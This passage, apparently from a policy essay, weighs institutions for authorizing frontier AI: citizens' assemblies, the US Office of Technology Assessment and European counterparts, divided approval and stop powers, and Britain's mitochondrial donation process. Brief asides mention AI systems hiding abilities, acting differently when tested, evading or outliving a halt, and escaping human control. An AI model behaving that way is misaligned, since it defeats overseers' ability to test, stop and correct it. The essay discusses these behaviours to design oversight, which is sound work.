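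In the EPFL AI Center's survey, 44 percent of all respondents had a degree and 11 percent placed themselves on the political right. Among those willing to attend for four days, the figures were 49 percent and 7 percent. The weighted draw slightly overcorrected for education and restored part of the right's share. It could not correct for the absence of the nine in ten people who never answered, and the center suspects that the technical subject put some of them off.

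Matching members on age and education doesn't guarantee that they match the public in their opinions. Suppose 60 percent of the public would approve an AI system, but opponents are twice as likely to accept an invitation. Only about 43 percent of the volunteers would then be supporters:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.43.

An assembly drawn from these volunteers would probably refuse the system. This weakens the earlier reply to Cristina Lafont, that an assembly of 200 would nearly always side with a 60 percent majority, because that calculation assumed a random sample.

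Organizers can also ask volunteers for their opinions and select members whose views match the public's. Britain's 2020 climate assembly chose its members partly by how worried they were about climate change, while the French convention used only demographic criteria. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that adjusting for opinion can look like an attempt to rig the result. For AI, that risk is worth taking if the organizers publish the method before the draw, because people feel strongly about the technology and those feelings probably affect who volunteers. Paying members would also help. Of the 172 processes with data, 43 percent offered neither payment nor expenses.

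### Who pays, frames the question and chooses the experts

*Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* claims that a lottery helps members avoid capture by interest groups or wealthy people. It does help, since a lobbyist can't know in advance whom to cultivate, but it doesn't protect the organizers, who usually choose the speakers and write the briefing papers. Members had a right to request information or invite their own speakers in only 35 percent of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied.

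The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to keep these roles apart. The EPFL AI Center organized it, co-funded it with a foundation, and supplied the main expert, Marcel Salathé. One of the assembly's 20 proposals called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. There is no sign that anyone pushed for this. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey. But members can't easily notice bias caused by what they were not told. If a frontier developer had played the same three roles, hardly anyone would trust the result.

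British Columbia managed this better. The government left the work to an independent staff, and two local political scientists designed the course with advice from an outside committee. The visiting lecturers included the scholar who wrote the assembly's main textbook and another from New Zealand, which uses the kind of mixed system the members eventually rejected.

Snohomish County went furthest in keeping an interested party away. To protect the assembly's independence, its executive didn't let county staff take part. Several members complained that they couldn't question the people who would have to follow their rules. An assembly on a frontier model would have the same difficulty if it excluded the developer, who knows the most about the model. The developer should testify, but someone else should choose the other witnesses.

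Limits on what members could discuss caused more trouble in Snohomish than money did. Some members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centers, but the facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own use of AI. One member, Jessica Rhodes, called the facilitators "very dismissive". She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The facilitators' position was reasonable, since the county can act only on what it controls. But the same reasoning could keep an assembly on the safety of one model from discussing whether anyone should build such models at all.

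A different kind of failure occurred in Ireland, where the organizers discovered in early 2018 that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had attended one weekend, which was about referendums and came after the votes on abortion. The mistake changed nothing important, but it shows that someone outside the polling company should check recruitment.

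### How long an assembly takes

All three political cases took more than two years from the official start to a law or a failed referendum. Much of that time was spent on government and parliamentary work and on campaigns, rather than on the assemblies' own work. Ireland's assembly dealt with abortion in five months, and amending the constitution took another 17 months.

Smaller exercises are faster. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) discussed the Snohomish assembly on January 31. According to Barrett and Greene, who write about local government, the members first met in May and settled their recommendations on June 6 and 7. The process therefore took at least four months, which is close to what the OECD's figures suggest. About half of the processes with data needed at least 12 weeks of preparation before the first meeting, and a typical citizens' jury then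 runs for five weeks.

Four months is too slow for judging routine releases, but a standing panel could save most of the preparation time. Toronto had one for city planning from 2015 to 2017. Organizers drew its 28 members by lot. The members trained for four days, then met for 11 full days over two years, advising on new questions as they came up. In the OECD's data, the number of permanent arrangements of this kind grew from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023. A standing AI panel could meet within days of an application, with members who already understood the tests. But developers would know who the members were for two years, so the panel would be less protected from lobbying than a short, one-time assembly.

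### After the members go home

Researchers know much less about lasting effects than about what happens during the meetings. In the cases the OECD collected up to 2019, the most common evaluation was an anonymous survey of participants. Only 17 percent had an academic analysis, and 7 percent had an independent evaluation. Participants who have just spent several weekends on a project and made friends there are likely to rate it highly.

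*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by Fishkin and colleagues, is one of the few controlled studies of later effects. It followed more than 500 American voters who had deliberated for a long weekend in 2019. About a year later, their voting still differed from the control group's, apparently because they had become more engaged in politics. This is encouraging evidence about participants, but it is much less certain that an assembly makes the rest of the public better informed or more willing to accept a decision. Support for British Columbia's proposal fell between 2005 and 2009, which suggests that any such effect can fade.

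Some members keep working after an assembly ends. The OECD notes that the French members formed an association, Les 150, to follow what became of their proposals. They criticized the government but had no power to make it reconsider. An assembly that set conditions for releasing an AI system would have the same problem if a developer broke them a year later, unless the law gave a permanent body the job of enforcing them.

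## What technology assessment offices have shown

Unlike a citizens' assembly, which usually breaks up once it has reported, a technology assessment office is permanent. It employs specialists who study the likely effects of new technology and report to a legislature, but it can't permit or forbid anything. Several countries have had such offices for decades, and their history shows how well a public body can examine a disputed technology and how long it lasts when powerful people dislike its findings.

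### How the American office worked

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, largely because its members were tired of depending on the executive branch for technical advice. They had to vote on a supersonic airliner, an antimissile system and a pipeline across Alaska, and the president's agencies had far more expertise on these than they did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska had complained in 1963 that committees often relied for advice on the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money.

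A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. It appointed the director for a six-year term and could dismiss the director early. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, an archive from 1995, describes how a typical study proceeded:

1. The chair of a congressional committee requested it, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board and the director could also start a study.
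2. Staff defined the question and wrote a proposal, which the board approved or rejected.
3. The office recruited an advisory panel of experts and representatives of affected groups, which met two or three times.
4. Staff and outside contractors gathered evidence and wrote a draft.
5. Outside experts, sometimes as many as a hundred, criticized the draft.
6. The board decided whether to release the report.

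The panel didn't have to reach a consensus. Peter Blair, an assistant director of the office, explained in 1994 that if one had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study. Reports set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, but seldom recommended one.

In its final vote, the board judged whether the staff had followed the process, not whether it liked the conclusions. One member voted to publish a study of the textile industry, then criticized some of its policy options in a press release the next day. Blair thought this was entirely proper because the member had kept constituents' interests out of the board's decision.

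From 1985, Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and temporary specialists brought the total to about 200. More than half of the research staff had doctorates. The budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, or about one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spent. The office produced about 750 documents in all, including full assessments and shorter papers.

### The missile defense study

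In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research program on defending the United States against nuclear missiles. Its official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and its critics called it "Star Wars". Lakoff and York (1989) write in *A Shield in Space?* that Reagan made the decision before specialists in defense technology had reviewed it, so Congress had to vote on funding a program that had not gone through the usual checks.

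The US Office of Technology Assessment expected a request for a study and hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, to examine space lasers and other weapons for missile defense. Two senators, one from each party, then asked the office to publish the results in time for a hearing in April 1984. Carter (1984) concluded in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* that a successful defense of this kind was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy.

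The Pentagon said the paper contained numerous errors and asked the office to withdraw it. The director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the criticisms to three outside experts, who advised against withdrawing it. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner 1984), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defense. Its better objection was that the board had never reviewed the paper, because it counted as a "background paper" instead of a full assessment. The paper had also cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without the board's approval. Yet many commentators treated it as the office's official verdict.

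In December 1985, Congress passed a spending law that ordered a fuller study of whether the system was feasible, whether it would survive an attack and whether anyone could write the software. The office recruited an 18-member panel that included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the computer scientist David Parnas, who had resigned from a Pentagon panel on SDI's software. It also invited SDI's chief scientist to observe.

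The office delivered a classified report at the end of August 1987, about 20 months after the request. It then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what the public could read. The Pentagon never released the last three chapters, which discussed how the Soviet Union might defeat the system. The office printed their tables of contents, summarized their conclusions and complained in the preface that such secrecy "stifles rational public debate".

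The public version, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI*, appeared in May 1988. It estimated that, even if development went extraordinarily fast, a first system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking Soviet warheads. The software was a deeper problem because engineers had made the long-distance telephone network dependable by running it for years and fixing what broke, but a missile shield would face its first full test in a nuclear war. The office saw a significant probability that the shield would then fail catastrophically, which it defined as losing at least 90 percent of its performance. The report included SDI officials' reply that they could test the software adequately.

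Newspapers simplified the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail the first time, although a probability can be large enough to take seriously and still be well below 50 percent. The office had offered Congress five options, from developing whatever was available soon to returning to the more modest research that preceded SDI, and had not told it to cancel the program.

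In July 1988, Congress passed a defense bill that would have authorized $4.1 billion for the Strategic Defense Initiative, about $800 million less than Reagan had requested. The bill limited spending on a space-based interceptor to $85 million and reserved at least $575 million for ground-based weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$299 Billion in Defense Funds OKd*. Reagan vetoed it, and Congress passed a revised bill in September.

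The attempt to move money away from space fits the office's doubts about whether satellites would survive an attack. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that Congress had already cut the request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. That was a 27 percent cut, compared with about 16 percent in the July 1988 bill, so Shuger's *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People* gives the office too much credit when it suggests that the office may have defeated SDI. The study probably gave skeptical members better arguments without changing many minds.

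### How good and how timely the studies were

Some of the office's other work had a clearer effect. It found that polygraph tests were highly unreliable for screening employees. Witnesses and legislators often cited the study in the hearings that led Congress to ban most private use of the tests in 1988. Congress also dropped a 10 percent tax credit meant to encourage industrial firms to save energy. According to Shuger, the office had found that the credit had almost no influence on whether firms did so, because nearly all of them rejected any energy-saving investment that took more than three years to pay back.

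Even critics respected the office's methods. Warner judged its quality controls about as careful as those of the other congressional agencies. This doesn't prove its forecasts were accurate, and the missile defense study can't show whether they were, because the United States never built the system the office had assessed.

Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation in technology policy, argued that the office gave a misleading impression of objectivity because its reports tended to obscure the value judgments analysts make when they decide which effects to study and how to compare them. Former staff rejected the related charge that the office ignored the public, since thousands of outsiders took part in its panels and workshops every year. But most of these outsiders were experts or spoke for organized groups, and the office had no regular way to find out what ordinary people would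 think after studying an issue.

The most common complaint was that the office was slow. Blair said a typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting indirect costs. If a committee chair requested a study in the third month of a 24-month Congress, the report would arrive between the 21st month and the 27th, when members were campaigning for reelection or a new Congress had begun.

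The office tried to help sooner through briefings, testimony and short papers. Carter's 1984 paper, for example, reached the senators in time for their hearing, but without the review that might have protected it from the charge of bias.

### Bimber's argument and the closure of 1995

In its early years, the office had trouble convincing people it was neutral. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Board members had also influenced the hiring of staff, but the board gave up that role in the late 1970s. Blair considered this change crucial to the office's later reputation.

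In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the office survived through a "strategy of neutrality". It worked for many committees whose leaders disagreed with one another, so taking sides would have pleased some of them and lost it the support of others. An expert who advises only a president has more to gain by defending the president's policy. On this view, an expert body's neutrality depends more on whom it has to please than on the character of its staff.

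A 1991 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, supports Bimber. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), the study found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. But this neutrality did not satisfy people who disliked a technical finding. In 1988, Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted".

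Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994, and the office closed on September 29, 1995. Representative Ron Packard, who defended the closure in the House, admitted the office had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. That claim was doubtful even then, because none of them specialized in long technical assessments. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* adds that two of the supposed substitutes, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later had fewer staff than when the office existed.

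Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames the office's closure on a political grudge. Many Republicans did distrust the office, partly because of the fight over the Strategic Defense Initiative. Yet Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save it by moving it into the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget by 32 percent, and Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported him. The Center for American Progress emphasizes House Speaker Newt Gingrich's campaign to shrink the congressional staff. That campaign explains why Congress was looking for cuts, but not why it closed this agency and kept the others.

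Bimber's answer to that question is the best one. He argues that the office had a less formal role in lawmaking than its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of most bills that committees approve, so members would have missed it almost immediately. No bill had to wait for a technology assessment. The office's neutrality may have added to the problem, because it left the office with many satisfied readers but few members willing to fight for it.

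The office resisted capture by industry fairly well, partly because its panels could criticize a report but not stop it. Warner wanted to let panels veto reports they considered biased or inaccurate. On missile defense, that would have given defense contractors a say in whether Congress could read doubts about a program that might pay them billions. George Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of influence. The evenly divided board also made it hard for one party to control the work, but the board could not protect the office from Congress's new majority, which controlled the budget.

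### GAO's assessments and attempts at revival

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Instead, it has relied mainly on GAO, its auditing agency. GAO's first technology assessment, on using biometrics such as fingerprints at the border, came out in November 2002, five months after Congress's deadline. By 2019, GAO had published 16, about one a year. That year it created a separate science and technology office with 49 analysts and announced plans to increase their number to 140.

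GAO has since examined AI several times. In an April 2025 report on generative AI's effects on people and the environment, it found that developers generally don't publish details of their energy and water use. GAO can demand records from federal agencies but usually not from private companies, so it could not obtain the missing information.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more secure than the Office of Technology Assessment was, because Congress also needs its audits. The Center for American Progress argues that GAO lacks the autonomy and culture that made the older office useful. GAO's technology assessment team also has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its subjects and defend its conclusions.

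In 2019, the House voted to spend $6 million on reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final law included nothing for it. That December, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology considered other ways to advise Congress at its *Experts Needed* (2019) hearing. The Belfer Center has proposed a Congressional Futures Office, and the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* proposes a modern successor to the old office. Attempts in both chambers to restore the funding have failed, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* by CSRL, an advocacy group. CSRL was still promoting the old office's record in an April 2026 pamphlet (CSRL, 2026).

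### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark's parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to encourage public debate as well as to advise politicians. The board became known for the consensus conference, which it adapted from an American method for settling medical questions. In the American version, a panel of specialists heard the evidence and wrote the conclusions. The Danish board gave that job to ordinary citizens:

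1. The board recruited about 15 people of different ages, occupations and levels of education, none of them experts on the subject.
2. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject. It then wrote its own questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them.
3. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them.
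4. The panel wrote a report on what its members agreed about.
5. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report, but they couldn't change the panel's opinions.

This procedure deals with part of Sclove's objection, because experts supply the facts and citizens make the value judgments openly. Its main weakness is that the panel is small. If 60 percent of the public would approve an AI system after studying it, a random panel of 15 would side with that majority only about 79 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent for an assembly of 200. The Danish panels aimed for consensus instead of voting, which gives a minority more influence but can produce vague conclusions.

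The Danish parliament sometimes acted on the conferences' results. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, it excluded work on genetically modified animals from a national research program. After a conference on food irradiation in 1989, it decided to allow the process only for dried spices. But Denmark had already passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, so parliament might have been cautious anyway. The researcher Simon Joss surveyed and interviewed members of parliament in the 1990s and found that most knew about the conferences, but that direct effects on legislation were much less common.

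The Danish board had a good reputation abroad, but in late 2011 the government decided to end the board's annual grant of about 10 million kroner, then worth less than $2 million. In 2012 the board lost its status as a public body and became a nonprofit foundation. It still organizes public consultations, but it has to find clients to pay for them.

### The German and British offices

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract that the Bundestag renews every few years. Each parliamentary group appoints a member to oversee the work, and these members choose subjects by consensus. This prevents the majority from using the office against the opposition, but it also lets any group block a study it fears.

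The German office does long studies much like those of its American predecessor. In 2011, for example, it concluded that if a large part of Germany lost electricity for weeks, supplies of food, water and medical care would begin to break down within days. Neither the government nor the opposition had much reason to resent this finding, which may help explain why the office has lasted.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 as a charity funded by donations. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. It is best known for four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. A member of parliament can read one shortly before a debate, but they are too short for the kind of analysis the American office did on missile defense.

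| | United States | Denmark | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period as a public body | 1972–1995 | Mid-1980s to 2012 | Since 1990 | Since 1993 |
| Who chose the subjects | Cross-party board, usually at a committee's request | The board itself | Members from every parliamentary group | A board of legislators and outside specialists |
| Best-known work | Reports of 200 to 300 pages | Consensus conferences | Long reports | Four-page briefings |
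| Power to stop a technology | None | None | None | None |

The German and British offices have outlasted several changes of government. Both are cheap and work closely with members of all the main parties. Their parliaments fund them, whereas the Danish board's grant came through a government ministry. Parliamentary funding can't be the whole explanation, though, since Congress funded the American office and closed it anyway. Neither the German nor the British office has had a fight as bitter as the one over SDI, so their record is little evidence of how an office could survive telling a government that its favorite technology will probably not work.

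### From advising on AI to authorizing it

The missile defense study is encouraging for anyone who wants a public body to examine AI. The office identified that SDI's software could not be tested realistically before the first occasion when its failure would be disastrous, and the same may be true of a highly capable AI system. A small agency understood this problem, explained it clearly to legislators and did not give way to the department running the program. It did so without building anything, and the 1972 law barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities. An AI examiner would need such facilities, because it has to run a model to find out what the model can do.

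Getting evidence is harder for an adviser than for an authorizing body. When the Pentagon withheld three chapters, the office could only complain in its preface. METR was in a similar position in 2026, when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind one of its assessments. An authorizing body could keep a system out of use until the developer handed over the evidence. An advisory office could at least have the power to subpoena a developer's test records. The American office's board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, which required support from both parties if every member voted.

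Full assessments would be too slow for individual models. The American office needed 18 months for a quick assessment, and the five developers in the earlier example would release 45 models in that time. An office could still study questions that stay relevant from one model to the next, such as which tests can detect a system that hides its abilities. Short briefings like Britain's could keep legislators informed in the meantime.

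Neutrality would also be much harder for a body that authorizes AI systems. The American office could give Congress five options and let its members choose. An authorizing body has to say yes or no, so each decision will anger either the developer or the people who fear the system. Congress closed the American office even though that office had never stopped anyone from acting, so a body that refuses permission to trillion-dollar companies should expect stronger attacks.

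The power to authorize deployment can also protect the body that holds it from being closed. Congress could close the Office of Technology Assessment without delaying any votes. If the law forbids deployment without approval, developers can't deploy anything while the agency that grants it is closed, so the industry has a reason to defend the agency's budget. It would have no such reason under OpenAI's plan, which lets a release go ahead if the evaluator is late. Developers could lobby to repeal an approval law instead, but Congress would have to vote openly to remove the requirement. In 1995 Congress closed its technology office by ending the funding, and left the law that created the office in force.

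## Dividing the decision among several bodies

The Office of Technology Assessment examined technologies and left the decisions to Congress. A law on AI could divide the work further, because authorizing a system involves four powers that different bodies could hold.

| Power | Question to settle | What the holder most needs | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable risk | How likely may a given harm be? | A public mandate | Legislature, advised by a citizens' assembly |
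| Judging a system against it | Does this system stay within the limit? | Expertise and full access | Public examiners |
| Permitting release | May it go into use, and on what conditions? | Independence and a duty to give reasons | Regulator |
| Stopping a system in use | Is it too dangerous to leave running? | Speed and current information | Developer and regulator |

### Setting a limit and applying it

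Older industries already separate the power to set acceptable levels of risk from the power to judge whether those levels are met. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An inspector can compare a plant's risk with these limits without deciding how many deaths the public should tolerate.

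AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a model whose ability to help with cyberattacks exceeds a certain level must have extra safeguards, but the threshold doesn't set an acceptable probability of an attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company promised only to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level.

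Many developers also measure a new model's risk against their own last model or a rival's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow without anyone noticing. If each release is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the one before, ten more releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every model passed the comparison.

The two British nuclear limits also suggest a way to separate judging a system from permitting it. Nobody could permit a system above the upper limit, and a system below the lower limit would need only the examiners' finding. Between the limits, a regulator would weigh the benefits and set conditions. For a new kind of AI system, the examiners' range of estimates might span both limits, so at first most cases would probably go to the regulator.

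Dividing the powers makes it harder to change the standard so that a system passes, since examiners who favor the system can't relax a limit the legislature set. But it also makes blame easier to avoid. After a disaster, the legislature could fault the tests, and the examiners could say they hadn't authorized the deployment.

### Whether stopping should be easier than permitting

The power to stop can fail because nobody uses it or because someone uses it wrongly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates the first failure with an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The second failure is pressing the button without cause, which can injure riders.

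The main argument for making it easier to stop a system than to permit one is that officials can lift a mistaken stop but can't undo a catastrophe. Suppose a three-day stop costs $300 million and would prevent $100 billion in damage if the danger is real. The stop is worthwhile, on average, if

p × $100 billion > $300 million, or equivalently p > 0.3 percent,

where p is the chance that the danger is real. Officials who had to show that harm was more likely than not would have to ignore most dangers of this kind.

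Some evidence also suggests that people stop AI systems too rarely. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Some of these incidents may not have required a stop, so the figure isn't a failure rate. A survey of forty laws and other instruments provides stronger evidence. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains who coordinates a stop or when the system may run again.

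Letting each body stop a system on its own has risks. A hospital or power company may come to depend on the system, so that switching it off endangers people. Officials can use stops to punish a company they dislike. Wrongful stops also become more likely as more bodies gain this power. If four bodies each wrongly stopped a system in 5 percent of years, independently of one another, the system would be wrongly stopped at least once in about 19 percent of years (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19).

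These objections apply mostly to long stops. One official could therefore have the power to stop a system briefly, while a different body decides whether the stop should continue. But being able to stop a system easily justifies permitting deployment more freely only if the stop would work. Perez points out that an AI agent halted in one place may keep running in another, or may get around the attempt to halt it. A stop will also do little once a model's weights are public.

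### The arithmetic of vetoes

Several bodies could also share the power to permit. Suppose four of them judge a release whose true value is +1 if good and −1 if harmful. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example of five developers, and each body approves if its estimate is above zero. A single body would approve a good release 84.1 percent of the time and a harmful one 15.9 percent of the time.

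If all four must agree, a good release passes with a probability of 0.841⁴, or about 50 percent, and a harmful one with a probability of 0.159⁴, or about 0.06 percent. If three of the four are enough, the probability is

a⁴ + 4a³(1 − a),

where a is the chance that one body approves. That gives about 88 percent for a good release and 1.4 percent for a harmful one. A veto for every body reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic body now decides for everyone.

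The choice between the two rules depends on how bad a harmful release would be. Requiring the fourth vote blocks another 38 of every 100 good releases and catches about 1.3 more of every 100 harmful ones. If good and harmful applications are equally common, the fourth vote is worthwhile only when the damage from a harmful release is more than 28 times the benefit of a good one. If one application in ten is harmful, the damage has to be about 250 times the benefit. The damage from an AI system escaping human control would probably exceed either threshold, while the damage from a faulty coding assistant would not. Unanimity is therefore a reasonable rule for releases that could do irreversible harm on a huge scale, but a poor one for most others.

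Both rules lose much of their value if the bodies rely on the same information. The table shows how the rules perform as the bodies' errors become more alike.

| Correlation between the bodies' errors | All four must agree: good release passes | All four must agree: harmful release passes | Three of four suffice: good release passes | Three of four suffice: harmful release passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
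| 0 (independent) | 50% | 0.06% | 88% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.1% | 83% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 6% | 82% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% |

If the four bodies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a harmful release gets past all of them more than thirty times as often as it would if their errors were independent. Four approvals based on the same developer's report may provide little more assurance than one. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a rule from the Babylonian Talmud under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict, because unanimity was taken to mean that the court had stopped looking for arguments in the defendant's favor. Each body should run some tests of its own and record its estimate before seeing the others', though AI regulators needn't go as far as rejecting a release because every body approved it.

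Political or commercial pressure pushes every estimate in the same direction. If fear of losing a race with China raised all four estimates by 0.5, a harmful release would pass 0.9 percent of the time if approval required all four votes, and 9 percent if it required only three.

Unanimity protects better against a captured body that always approves, while the three-vote rule protects better against one that always refuses. If the industry controls one body and has it approve every release, a harmful release passes about 0.4 percent of the time under unanimity and 7 percent under the three-vote rule. If a faction controls one body and has it refuse every release, unanimity blocks everything, but the three-vote rule still lets through 60 percent of good releases.

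Voting also discards information, because a body that barely approves counts as much as one that is certain. If the four bodies averaged their independent estimates and set the approval threshold so that harmful releases passed as rarely as under unanimity, they would approve 78 percent of good releases instead of 50 percent. But a dishonest body could swing the average with an extreme estimate.

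### How Britain authorized mitochondrial donation

Britain divided a decision of this kind when it legalized mitochondrial donation, a form of in vitro fertilization (IVF). Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause incurable diseases, some of them fatal. To avoid passing on the faults, an embryologist moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nuclear DNA removed. The child then has DNA from three people.

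Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015) give most of the dates in *Research into Policy*. They belong to the Newcastle team that developed the technique in Britain, and they wrote partly to answer critics who said the law was rushed. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, took part at almost every stage.

| Step | Who acted | Dates | Time |
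|---|---|---|---|
| License for research | HFEA | May 2004 to September 2005 | 16 months |
| Law allowing later regulations | Parliament | Passed in 2008 | Nearly 2 years of debate |
| First scientific review | Expert panel | February to April 2011 | 2 months |
| Public dialogue and advice to ministers | HFEA | 2012 to March 2013 | At most 15 months |
| Draft regulations and consultation | Government | June 2013 to December 2014 | 18 months |
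| Debates and votes | Parliament | December 2014 to February 2015 | 10 weeks |
| Wait until the regulations took effect | | February to October 2015 | 8 months |
| Further review and approval for patients | Expert panel and HFEA | October 2015 to December 2016 | Over 13 months |
| License for the first clinic | HFEA | December 2016 to March 2017 | 3 months |

The expert panel convened by the HFEA updated its review in 2013 and 2014, and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe. A minister told the House of Commons that the panel's members had broad expertise and no direct or commercial interest, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2015* (2015). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, reviewed the ethics separately and supported the treatment in June 2012.

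*Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015) describes how the dialogue combined several methods. Thirty people met twice in workshops to study the subject, interviewers questioned almost 1,000 members of the public, and 1,836 people and organizations answered an online questionnaire. The dialogue also included two public meetings and a focus group of people affected by mitochondrial disease. More than half of those interviewed were positive about the technique. Only the online questionnaire, which anyone could answer, had slightly more opponents than supporters, so ministers who relied on it alone would have misjudged public opinion.

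The House of Commons approved the regulations on mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128 on February 3, 2015, and the House of Lords approved them by 280 to 48 three weeks later. Parliament allowed the technique only for preventing serious mitochondrial disease, and no clinic could use it yet. A clinic first needed a specific license beyond its permission for ordinary IVF, according to the *Statement on mitochondrial donation* from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA advised clinics to wait for a fourth scientific review before applying.

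That review found that a child might still develop the disease, because a few faulty mitochondria can travel with the mother's DNA, and in some laboratory cell lines they had multiplied until they outnumbered the healthy ones. The panel recommended the treatment only for women who couldn't rely on the safer method of testing embryos. On December 15, 2016, all ten HFEA members present agreed, and two absent members had sent their support (Barton, 2016, *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016*). They also adopted numerical standards for clinics, including an embryo survival rate above 70 percent and an average carryover of mitochondrial DNA of no more than 2 percent.

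One HFEA committee then licenses each clinic, and another approves each patient. The HFEA reported that by July 2025 it had approved 35 patients and eight babies had been born.

The powers partly overlapped. The panel's chair, Andy Greenfield, was also an HFEA member and took part in the decision on the panel's advice. The panel said that limiting the treatment to certain women was an ethical decision rather than a scientific one, so the scientists had helped to set the acceptable risk as well as measure it. The overlap probably did little harm, because most HFEA members at the meeting were lay people, who debated the advice in public and could have rejected it.

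Hawkes (2015) reports in *UK's approval of mitochondrial donation shows how decisions on gene editing can be made* that the government's chief scientific adviser called the process a blueprint for later decisions on altering the genome. Haimes and Taylor, in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, consider such praise overstated. They also object to the name "mitochondrial donation", because the donor provides an egg and the embryologist moves the parents' DNA, not the mitochondria. The gentler name may have won the technique some support.

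### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

More than twelve years passed between Newcastle's application for a research license and the HFEA's approval for patients. In that time a frontier developer would release dozens of models. The HFEA could also consider each patient individually because there were so few, but no regulator could do that for a system with hundreds of millions of users. An AI system, unlike an embryo, can also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

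The main risk of mitochondrial donation falls on a child whose parents chose the treatment, whereas an AI system may endanger people who never agreed to its use. National control is therefore less effective for AI, because a badly controlled system can endanger people in other countries. Mitochondrial donation is also available abroad, but a badly run foreign clinic mainly endangers the families who use it. Children have been born after the treatment in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece, according to BioNews. Some foreign clinics now sell it as an infertility treatment to women who have no mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400, although the evidence that it helps is very weak (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*).

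The order of the steps is easier to copy than their length. In 2008, Parliament gave itself the power to allow the treatment, which it used seven years later, and it settled the permitted purpose before any clinic could apply. Legislators could decide which risks from AI are acceptable before a particular model exists, leaving only the testing and the permit for the weeks before release.

### Named decision-makers and published times

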